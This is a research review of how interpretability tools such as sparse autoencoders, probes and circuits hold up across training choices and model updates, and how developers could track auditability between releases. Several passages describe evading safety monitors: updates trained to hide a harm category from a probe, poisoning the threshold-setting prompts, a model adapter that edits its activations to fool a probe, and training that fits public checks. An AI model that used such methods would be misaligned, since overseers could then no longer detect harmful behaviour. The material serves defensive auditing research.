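*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI researchers in November 2025, provides the clearest evidence that a training recipe can make a language model easier to interpret. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This method trains the model to work with few connections, unlike pruning a finished model, which removes connections it learned to use.

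The researchers tested 20 simple tasks, such as whether a string that opened with a double quotation mark should close with a double or a single one. To find the circuit for a task, they attached an on-off switch to every node in the network. A node here is very small, such as one neuron or one coordinate that a layer reads from the residual stream. A node that is switched off outputs its average value over the training text. With the model's weights fixed, the researchers trained the switches to minimise

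$$\text{task loss} + c \cdot (\text{number of nodes switched on}),$$

where $c$ sets how much weight to give to a small circuit. They then adjusted the number of nodes until the task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

A circuit's size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between its nodes. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a similar dense model's, whatever task loss the researchers chose. The circuits were also necessary, because switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely harmed performance on its task.

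Some of the 16-fold difference may come from how the researchers counted edges. They removed nodes rather than individual edges, so in a dense model every weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge, however small. Ten nodes connected to ten others have 100 edges in a dense matrix but might have 15 in a sparse one. Many of the dense model's edges might be negligible, and removing them would narrow the gap.

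The circuits the researchers worked out by hand don't depend on this comparison. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

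A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100. From this circuit, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

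The researchers studied three circuits this way, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other jobs, though less than in dense models. Replacing nodes with their average value is a weaker test than replacing them with values from other inputs, and the circuits did much worse on the latter.

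### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, in large part because of hardware. AI chips get their speed from specialised circuits that multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights can't use those circuits efficiently. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software could reduce the computing power needed, but the researchers conclude that sparse models can't match the efficiency of dense ones.

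When the researchers made a model wider without adding nonzero weights, it predicted code better and had smaller circuits. But they have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than even a small commercial language model has.

A sparse model could still help an auditor examine a dense one. In early experiments, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for which type of quotation mark had opened a string, then used a bridge to make the equivalent change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other type of mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. To reduce the compute needed, the researchers propose training such a sparse model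 only on text relevant to one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

Circuit size is only one possible measure of readability. Another is whether a circuit's nodes are simply on or off, because a node is harder to explain when its exact strength matters. When the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance, although their circuits were larger. A developer who optimised for small circuits could therefore end up with nodes that are harder to explain.

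### Ordinary choices in language models

Few developers would accept a hundredfold increase in cost, but the OpenAI researchers also report the effects of more ordinary choices. Training on more text lowered the models' loss but generally made their circuits larger. If the same is true of dense models, training for longer to improve capability also makes circuits harder to trace. Smaller attention heads seemed to have clearer roles, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal. Adding an attention sink, which lets a head attend to nothing in particular, gave cleaner attention circuits with little effect on the loss. The researchers also kept a bug in the schedule for removing weights, because fixing it seemed to make the models slightly worse and slightly harder to interpret.

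Mixture-of-experts models could have a larger effect. In this design, which many large language models use, each token passes through only a few of many separate blocks, called experts. The OpenAI researchers suggest that this could reduce the need for the same weights to serve many purposes, and they propose combining it with sparse weights. They did not test either idea. The weights within each expert are normally dense, so a mixture of experts would not by itself produce the small circuits they found.

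Little is known about how weight decay and the choice of optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) affect a language model's readability. Pearce's finding that weight decay leaves fewer patterns to read comes from digit classifiers, and Dreyer and colleagues leave weight decay to future work. But these choices are among the easiest to study. A researcher could train several small language models on the same text, vary only the weight decay or the optimizer, and compare refit probes, feature dictionaries and circuits at the same loss.

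## Can the measurements tell a less readable model from a badly fitted tool?

Most evidence about auditability compares a tool's score on two versions of a model, but that score may depend more on the tool than on the model. A feature dictionary changes a great deal when researchers retrain it from a new random seed, and some quality scores improve when the model breaks. The features that survive an update may not be the ones that matter. A probe may respond to the words of a prompt, which updating the model doesn't change. If scores do depend mostly on the tool, reports that a tool still works are as doubtful as reports that it has failed.

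### Dictionaries that depend on their random start

The seed sets a sparse autoencoder's random starting weights. When Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on one model with different seeds, 1% to 4% of features matched, and they treat that rate as the noise level. Between an original model and a lightly pruned one, 50% to 80% of features matched. They conclude that this rate, 18 to 29 times the noise level, reflects genuine effects of pruning.

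But the two dictionaries in each of those pairs apparently started from the same seed. If they hadn't, a pruned model's dictionary would resemble the original's about 20 times more closely than a second dictionary for the original does, which seems unlikely.

| Models compared | Same starting seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original and original | 100%, if nothing else differs | 1–4% |
| Original and lightly pruned | 50–80% (apparently) | Not reported |

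Two dictionaries trained from the same random start can match even if they have learned nothing in common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tracked a dictionary during training. After 5% of the steps it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its feature directions had barely moved from their random start. If two directions each have a cosine of $a$ with a shared start and have otherwise moved in unrelated ways, the cosine between them is $a^2$. At $a = 0.85$ that is 0.72, which passes the usual cutoff of 0.7 for a match.

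Borobia and colleagues also trained their dictionaries briefly. Their settings imply that each dictionary was trained on the same 1.5 million tokens of text about 27 to 55 times, and their learning rate was a quarter of Korznikov's. Many directions may therefore have stayed close to their initial values. The survival rates fell as pruning got heavier, so they do depend on the model, but they probably overstate the share of features that the model kept.

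The empty cell in the table would settle this. If $m_{\text{within}}$ is the match rate between different seeds on one model and $m_{\text{across}}$ is the rate between different seeds on the two models, a fairer survival rate is

$$\frac{m_{\text{across}}}{m_{\text{within}}}.$$

If the rate were 76% within a model and 57% across models, survival would be 57/76, or 75%. If the rate within a model were only 3%, the ratio would be too noisy to use, so the dictionaries have to be reasonably stable within a model.

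In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for a tiny Pythia model from three seeds. They labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both other dictionaries and unstable if it had a match in neither. Of the labelled features, 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion. Sparser dictionaries were also more stable. At the end of training, 64% of the whole dictionary was stable with 64 active features per token, but only 3% was with 256. Every seed used the same data in the same order, which probably made matching easier. Even so, much of the instability that Borobia and colleagues found may come from short training and a strict matching rule.

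Larger dictionaries for larger models share fewer features across seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found a 30% overlap with a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% with a smaller one for Pythia-160M. The same paper reports that Google used one seed for every dictionary in its Gemma 2 collection, so features may match between those dictionaries because of the shared seed.

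### What an unstable feature is

A feature that fails to reappear when a dictionary is retrained may still reflect structure in the model's activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared either in nearly every other run or in almost none. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run.

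Suppose one run describes a four-dimensional region with four perpendicular features, and a second run uses four features that each mix the first four equally, with different signs. Both sets describe the region completely, but every cosine between them is 0.5 or −0.5, so an auditor who counts matching features would find none and report that all four were lost.

An average score can hide changes in which features a dictionary recovers. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on synthetic data with known features. Across three seeds, 55% of the features changed between "recovered" and "not recovered", while the average recovery score moved by at most 0.0054. A stable average therefore gives little assurance to an auditor who relies on one particular feature, such as one for deception.

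Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with dictionaries that differ between runs. *Position* (2025) proposes that papers report a standard score for how closely the dictionaries from two runs agree. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the single-pass encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation, which made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent than the average of six standard methods. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most, with almost no loss of explained variance. Lim and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require training a second dictionary. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. Surprisingly, features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable.

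Keeping one dictionary fixed, as Duan did for quantization, removes seed noise, but it also counts harmless drift as degradation. Suppose an update rotates a feature by 30 degrees without weakening it. The old encoder now picks up 87% of the feature and half of any signal at right angles to it. If that signal is independent of the feature and varies as much, the encoder's output has a correlation of 0.87 with the old values, and the feature counts as degraded. A dictionary trained on the updated model might still find the feature at full strength.

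Dictionaries therefore need the same control as probes, which is a version refitted to the new model. Gupte and colleagues trained such a version for pruning.

### Scores that improve as the model fails

Reconstruction error is a poor measure of readability when the model itself gets worse. As Borobia and colleagues removed more of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda, newly trained dictionaries explained more of the variance.

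| Weights removed | Perplexity | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 36.7% |
| 20% | 286 | 36.3% |
| 30% | 822 | 35.0% |
| 40% | 9,315 | 30.8% |
| 50% | 34,020 | 27.8% |
| 60% | 110,751 | 24.1% |

If we ignore the perplexity column, the model seems to become easier to interpret after pruning. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning simplified the activations. A damaged model makes fewer distinctions, and a dictionary with 64 active features per token can describe a few distinctions well. But Google's fixed dictionary fitted the same model less well after pruning. Whether pruning seemed to help or harm therefore depended on whether the dictionary was refitted.

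Removing 30% of Llama's weights raised perplexity much less, and the error of new dictionaries rose slightly, from 35.6% to 37.3%. This kind of comparison is trustworthy because the two models have similar abilities.

Even in a healthy model, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with firing rates that varied widely, as in real models. Four standard kinds of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of which fired often.

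### Readable features in an untrained network

A score meant to show what a model has learned should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They scored each feature by how well a language model's description of it predicted which tokens activated it. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

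This is probably because a random network still receives each word as a distinct pattern and passes much of that pattern on. A feature that fires on one word is easy to describe, even if the network has computed little. Heap and colleagues did find that the variety of tokens activating a feature separated trained models from random ones. This variety grew with depth in trained models, while features in random ones stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

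Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries learn nothing from training. The gap between trained and random copies was wider in the smallest models, and earlier studies of a one-layer transformer and of chess-playing models had found clear differences. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the Jacobian, a table of how much each feature after a computation changes with each feature before it. These tables had far fewer large entries in trained networks than in random ones, including for ordinary dictionaries. Measures of computation may therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones even when descriptions of features do not.

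Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, every feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the descriptions of this dictionary's features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary, and it did about as well at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The scores do reflect some differences. The trained dictionary explained significantly more variance than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons and was significantly better at editing in 20 of them. But if replacing learned directions with nearly random ones changes a score by only two hundredths, an ordinary change in training could do real harm without visibly changing the score. This insensitivity weakens claims that a dictionary still works more than claims that it has failed.

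### Do the surviving features matter more?

Borobia and colleagues tested whether the features that survive pruning are the important ones. For three models, they took the 100 features that matched best between the original and pruned versions and the 100 that matched worst. They removed one feature at a time from the dictionary's reconstruction, put the result into the running model, and used KL divergence to measure how far its next-token probabilities moved.

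Removing a surviving feature from the original Gemma 3 moved the output by 0.695, and removing a lost one moved it by 0.696. Across six conditions, the two groups differed by at most 1.2%. The researchers conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

The test probably could not have found a difference. As the paper describes it, the test compares each result with the untouched model, so each figure includes the error from swapping in the reconstruction, and this dictionary missed 37% of the variance. With 64 of 9,216 features active at a time, an average feature fires fewer than two times in a 256-token prompt. Removing it should do little, so a shift of 0.7 that is almost identical for both groups looks like reconstruction error. The test lacks a simple control, which would measure the effect of inserting the full reconstruction with nothing removed and subtract it from each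 figure. Until someone runs that control, the result is not evidence that survival and importance are unrelated.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a more sensitive test comparing features that were stable across seeds with features that weren't. They removed growing numbers of each and measured how the damage increased. Because unstable features fire less often, they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The experiment shows that a causal test can separate important features from unimportant ones, although stability across seeds isn't the same as survival after an update.

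### Wording as a floor for probes

The sceptic's main point about probes is that harmful prompts use different words from harmless ones. Tsatsos cites a strong example, *False Sense of Security* by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026). Their probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and phrasing typical of instructions. Simple word counts performed as well as the probes, and both methods failed on new kinds of prompt.

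On XSTest, prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 0.508 and single words 0.679, both below the 0.728 of the character classifier described earlier. The probes' lead over that classifier, which reached 0.640 on OR-Bench, varied widely:

| Base model | Lead over text, XSTest | Lead over text, OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 29% |
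| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 29% |

The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions and 59% to 81% of toxic prompts, so they detect something relevant, but part of what they detect is the appearance of harm. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

When two versions of a model are compared, the text-only score is a floor for the probe's score, because the probe could still use the prompts' wording if an update erased the concept of harm. On XSTest, such an erasure would lower the score of Llama's probe from 0.908 to roughly 0.73. Distillation lowered it by only 0.011, so wording alone can't explain why the probe kept working. On OR-Bench, the same erasure would lower the score only from 0.669 to about 0.640. Distillation raised that score by 0.042,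 so a loss of 0.03 would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. Llama's OR-Bench result therefore gives almost no evidence of whether the concept survived.

The true floor may be somewhat higher, since a model can represent wording better than character counts do. A stricter baseline would be a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, which processes the same words but has learned no concepts.

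### A design that isolates one training choice

Take a developer who wants to know whether stronger weight decay makes a language model harder to audit. A fair test needs the following:

1. **Several models per setting.** They share the data and architecture and differ only in weight decay and the random seed. If a score has a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds, the difference between two settings with $n$ models each has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s = 0.01$, that is 0.01 for two models per setting and 0.005 for eight. An effect of one percentage point would be lost in the noise in the first case and just visible in the second.
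2. **Equal loss.** Weight decay can change how fast a model learns, so the researcher compares checkpoints that predict text equally well. Those checkpoints may have seen different amounts of text, so a second comparison at equal data is useful. The models should also perform equally on the task under audit, because average loss can hide a difference there.
3. **Refitted tools with several seeds.** Models trained from different random weights arrange their features along different directions, so neither a frozen probe nor the cosine between two features means much. The researcher can instead match features by when they fire on the same text. For an update to an existing model, frozen tools belong in the test too, since the gap between frozen and refitted scores measures drift.
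4. **Baselines that contain no learned concept.** These are a text-only classifier for probes, and random weights for both probes and dictionaries.
5. **A causal test.** Removing a feature should change the relevant behaviour more than removing a random feature that fires equally often, after subtracting reconstruction error.

Duan's comparison of pruning with 6-bit rounding at similar perplexity nearly meets the second condition. In Pythia, perplexity rose by 13.5% under pruning and 14.7% under rounding, and almost equal shares of features survived (61.0% and 62.4%). In Gemma, perplexity rose by 6.1% under pruning and 4.0% under rounding, while 38.6% of features survived pruning and 51.3% survived rounding. Pruning may therefore harm Gemma's features more than rounding does for a similar rise in perplexity, but the rises were not matched exactly, and the dictionary was fixed, so some of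 the loss could be drift.

Other studies meet different conditions. Bau and colleagues changed one training setting at a time in an image classifier, kept accuracy within about a percentage point, and trained three versions from different random weights, but they measured only whether single neurons matched labelled concepts. OpenAI's researchers compared sparse and dense transformers at similar loss and checked their circuits causally, but few developers would make their models sparse. Li and colleagues varied the total amount of text along with the share that was toxic, and ran each mixture twice. Szablewski and colleagues matched how often each planted quirk appeared, the behavioural equivalent of matching loss. Tsatsos refitted the probes and included a text-only baseline, but the released models differ from their base models in many ways.

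Duan's matched pair may be the easiest place to start. Training new dictionaries from several seeds on the rounded and pruned versions of Gemma would show whether the missing features are gone or have only moved.

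## How auditability could be tracked from one release to the next

Controlled experiments can show what a training choice tends to do. A developer about to ship an update has the narrower question of whether the auditing tools that worked on the last release still work on this one. The developer can answer much of that question by running stored prompts through both models, and can add the results to a running record with each release.

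### What to record

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the frozen probe | Harmful prompts that no longer rank above harmless ones | A shift that moves all scores together |
| AUROC of a refit probe | Loss of the information itself | A probe that now relies on wording or another cue |
| Stored harmless prompts flagged at the deployed threshold | A probe that has become too sensitive or too permissive | Harmful prompts whose scores fall while harmless ones stay put |
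| Feature survival with the old dictionary | Labels that no longer fit | New features, and whether a failed feature is gone or only rotated |
| Circuit size at fixed faithfulness | A computation that has spread over more connections | A computation that has moved elsewhere without growing |

Circuits can also be tested both frozen and refit. The developer can run the old circuit in the new model to see how faithful it still is, then extract a new circuit and compare its size with the old one's at the same faithfulness.

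Checking a probe requires labelled harmful prompts from each category as well as harmless ones. Shire and Kim showed this by training model updates to hide one category of harm from a probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attacked models passed checks of both AUROC and the false-positive rate, although the probe caught at least 10 percentage points fewer harmful prompts in that category. Testing the probe on separate sets of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the drop in all three models. Shire and Kim added this test after the attack, so an attacker who expected it might be harder to catch. But ordinary training could also weaken a probe on one category by accident, and a few dozen prompts per category take little space to store.

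Small changes can add up unnoticed if each release is compared only with the one before. If the share of harmless prompts flagged rises by 20% at each update, it more than doubles after four updates (1.2⁴ = 2.07). The record therefore also needs a comparison with the release on which the developer set the threshold.

### An invented record for one release

Every number in this table is invented, as is the model.

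| Check | Version 5.0 | Version 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probe, frozen: AUROC | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| Harm probe, refit: AUROC | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| Harm probe, frozen: harmless prompts flagged | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Harm probe, frozen: harmful prompts flagged | 57% | 72% |
| Deception probe, frozen: AUROC | 0.910 | 0.790 |
| Deception probe, refit: AUROC | 0.910 | 0.800 |
| Old dictionary: features surviving | 100% | 81% |
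| Old refusal circuit: faithfulness | 85% | 71% |
| Refusal circuit at 85% faithfulness: edges | 240 | 310 |

The harm probe ranks prompts almost as well as before but flags three times as many harmless ones. Raising the threshold would bring the share of harmless prompts it flags back to 1%. If the scores follow bell curves, the probe would then catch about 55% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than in version 5.0.

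Refitting the deception probe recovers only 0.01 of the 0.12 it lost, so the new model represents deception less clearly at that layer, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. The developer should try other layers and token positions before concluding that the update erased the information.

Some of the dictionary's failed features may still be in the model, only rotated to a different direction. Training a new dictionary would show whether they are, and until then an auditor shouldn't rely on the old labels for those features. The old circuit diagram now leaves out part of how the model refuses requests, and matching its original quality takes 29% more edges.

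### Choosing which probes to test first

Testing every probe after every update takes a lot of work if the tests need fresh labels or long transcripts. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by how much AUROC they would lose, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. Its inputs included the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and the distance between the two classes' average activations in the original model.

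The predictor had to beat simple lookup tables, which predict the average loss in similar cases. Duan scored both by how well their ranking matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. On a family of updates absent from the training data, the predictor scored 0.72 and the best table 0.58. The scores were 0.67 and 0.62 for an unseen property, and 0.67 and 0.64 for an unseen model. The gain for the unseen model was too small to meet the standard Duan had set in advance.

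The result for unseen families probably overstates how well the predictor does on them. Duan counted LoRA and merged LoRA as separate families, although they damage probes almost identically, so when one was left out, the predictor could still learn from the other.

Even so, the ranking could save work. A developer who could retest only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by using the predictor than by using the alternatives. Duan recommends using it to decide what to test first, not to replace testing. It would save little work for simple probes on short prompts, because one pass over the stored prompts yields the activations for every probe at every layer.

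### Checking and re-setting the threshold

To find out whether a threshold still works, Shire and Kim propose an estimated-rate check that needs only the stored harmless prompts. It treats their scores as a bell curve and compares the share beyond the threshold $T$ before and after the update:

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1)}{1-\Phi((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0)}.$$

As in the two-moment model, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with subscript 0 for before the update and 1 for after. For example, if $T$ is 2.33 and the scores rise by 0.4 standard deviations, $G$ is 2.7. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

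Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of update and layer. They decided which were damaged by applying the same limits to the actual false-positive rate.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting the stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

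Counting works about as well as the formula, so a developer can use whichever is easier. A test for any change raises too many false alarms, since many shifts in the scores do no harm. The estimated-rate check can also miss damage. When Qwen2.5-7B was updated from base to instruct, few layers were damaged, and the check missed about two thirds of them.

If the rate has moved, the developer can reset the threshold so that 1% of the stored prompts exceed it on the new model. This takes one pass over 1,000 prompts and no new labels. In nine tests, the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But resetting the threshold does not restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral update that had caused the most false alarms, the probe with its reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

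The stored prompts used to set the threshold must not include harmful ones. A 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts allows ten of them to score above it. When Shire and Kim replaced ten with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest, those ten were the only prompts above the threshold. The threshold was then higher than the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe caught less than 2% of harmful ones. Shire and Kim were considering a deliberate attack, but accidentally labelling ten high-scoring harmful prompts as harmless could have the same effect.

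The prompts also have to come from the same source for each release. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. They set the probe's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. On the same model, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test transcripts but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A developer who switched prompt sources between releases could record a nearly tenfold change in the flag rate that the update didn't cause.

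Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored prompts because its share of harmful prompts can change. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps a probe's threshold at the same rank among recent prompts. When the harmful share rose from 1% before the update to 5% after it, the threshold became so strict that the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

### Why realignment fixed the ranking but often not the alarm rate

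Moving the threshold doesn't help if the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Duan repaired such probes by realignment. For each update and layer, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and then applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations.

Of the 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the results often exceeded it. The personal-data probes, which were the most fragile, returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The probes got worse when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting the map, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

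Shire and Kim applied realignment to 27 updates and measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold. The rate differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates when the map was fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 when the map could only rotate or reflect the activations.

Both results can be true because realignment can restore the order of the scores, which is all that AUROC measures, without restoring their scale. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 2.33, and the map shrinks every score by 20%. The threshold is now 2.91 standard deviations above the mean, and the probe flags 0.2% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. Ridge regression shrinks its predictions by design, so such errors are unsurprising.

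Duan's probes had also lost much of their AUROC before repair, while Shire and Kim's had lost hardly any, so realignment had almost nothing to fix by Duan's measure. A developer whose probe ranks examples badly could realign it first and then reset the threshold on the realigned scores. If only the false-positive rate has changed, resetting the threshold is enough.

### Probes that read distances

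Bakker and Louizos tried to build a probe that needs less repair in the first place, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026). An anchored probe reads the angles between an input's activation and the activations of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors:

$$\theta(h(x), h(a_i)) = \arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(a_i)\|}.$$

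With two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the activation (3, 4) becomes the angles 53° and 37°. An ordinary linear classifier then learns from the angles. The local version uses one layer, while the global version first joins the activations of several layers into one long vector, so nobody has to choose a layer.

The table shows how many points of AUROC (out of 100) each kind of frozen XSTest probe lost under the LoRA and QLoRA refusal training described earlier.

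| Model | Standard probe | Global anchored probe | Local anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 6.5 to 13.0 |

The global probes held up much better than standard probes, but the local probes did worse than standard ones on the larger model. So reading angles can't fully explain the global probes' advantage. Perhaps an update moves prompts and anchors together, leaving the angles between them unchanged. Bakker and Louizos tested this by recomputing the anchors with the updated model, which did not reliably help the global probes and sometimes made them worse. Much of the gain may instead come from combining six layers, since each standard probe read only one. Fitting a standard probe to the same six layers would show how much the anchors add.

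Anchored probes can also be used in a release record when a new model's activations have a different width. A frozen probe can't be applied to such a model, so Shire and Kim left out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. An anchored probe has one input per anchor whatever the width, so the auditor only has to run the anchors through the new model. Across tasks, probes transferred between unrelated models kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance.

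The average includes some complete failures. A transferred probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. Losses were also larger when measured at a fixed false-positive rate than when measured by AUROC. In one safety task, transfer lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890, but the share of positives caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. The tests after model updates measured only AUROC, so an anchored probe's threshold would still need checking after an update.

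### What developers report about probes in production

Google DeepMind has said more than most developers about using probes in a commercial product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the probes used to detect cyber-attack requests in Gemini. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model for the same job. The error rate was lower than with either method alone when only the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores were sent to a language model.

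Kramár and colleagues tested how well the probes worked when the prompts changed, but not when Gemini changed. A simple linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, so a developer's stored prompts should include long ones. The two-stage design also lets a developer track, without labels, the share of traffic passed to the language model. If that share jumps after an update, the probe's scores have probably shifted.

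Probes take little compute to run but can take a lot to refit. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, or by 0.6% with an extra processor for the probe. To train it, they passed 2.1 billion tokens of transcripts through Beam, and refitting it on the same data for a new version would require passing them all through that version. A developer could reasonably check thresholds and frozen probes at every update, refit probes when those checks fail, and save the demanding work of building new dictionaries and circuits for major releases.

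Developers publish system cards, which report on the safety and abilities of new models. According to Kramár and colleagues, these cards describe the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. System cards would be a natural place for a release record, provided that each internal measure appeared beside its value for the previous model, both measured with the same prompts and tools.

### Whether outside assessors could keep the record

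A developer that keeps its own record also chooses what to publish, which is a reason to involve outsiders. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already examined a series of them. The list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* runs from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and most entries were partnerships with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given outside groups early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups assessed areas including long-horizon autonomy, deception and laboratory planning.

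Those assessments cover what a model can do and how it behaves, but a release record needs activations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers provided their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and information about how they monitor AI internally. A frozen probe can't be applied to that text. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each release. Periodic assessments would suit a record of long-term trends but could miss an update that broke a probe and was replaced before the next assessment.

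The embedded assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November 2026 may be better placed to track auditability, because they could run the same checks on every update from inside the company. They would need access to activations and older checkpoints, or a developer willing to run their tests for them. If the developer ran the tests, an assessor could keep a consistent record without holding the weights.

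### When a measure becomes a target

If a developer blocks releases whose frozen-probe AUROC has fallen, its engineers will favour training recipes that preserve the AUROC. Such a recipe might keep the whole model readable, or it might preserve only the direction the probe uses while the computation an auditor cares about changes elsewhere.

Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to try about 2,500 probe designs, and the score it optimised improved more than performance on separate test data. In a related search for prompts that could defeat safeguards, some early winners scored well because they were so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring rule counted a missing reply as a success. They advise tracking measures that the search does not optimise.

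Training a model directly on a probe's scores is riskier than using them to choose between finished models. Alfano and colleagues want to investigate probe scores as a training signal, and say robustness under such optimisation is an open question. Shire and Kim cite work in which a model with a tiny adapter learned to edit its activations along the direction a probe measured. Refitting the probe on the model's ordinary activations did not prevent evasion.

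An assessor could reduce the risk that training fits the test by keeping some of the probes and prompts private. At each release, the developer would see its results on the public set, and the assessor would compare them with results on the private set. If the public scores stayed high while the private ones fell, training would probably have begun to fit the public set.
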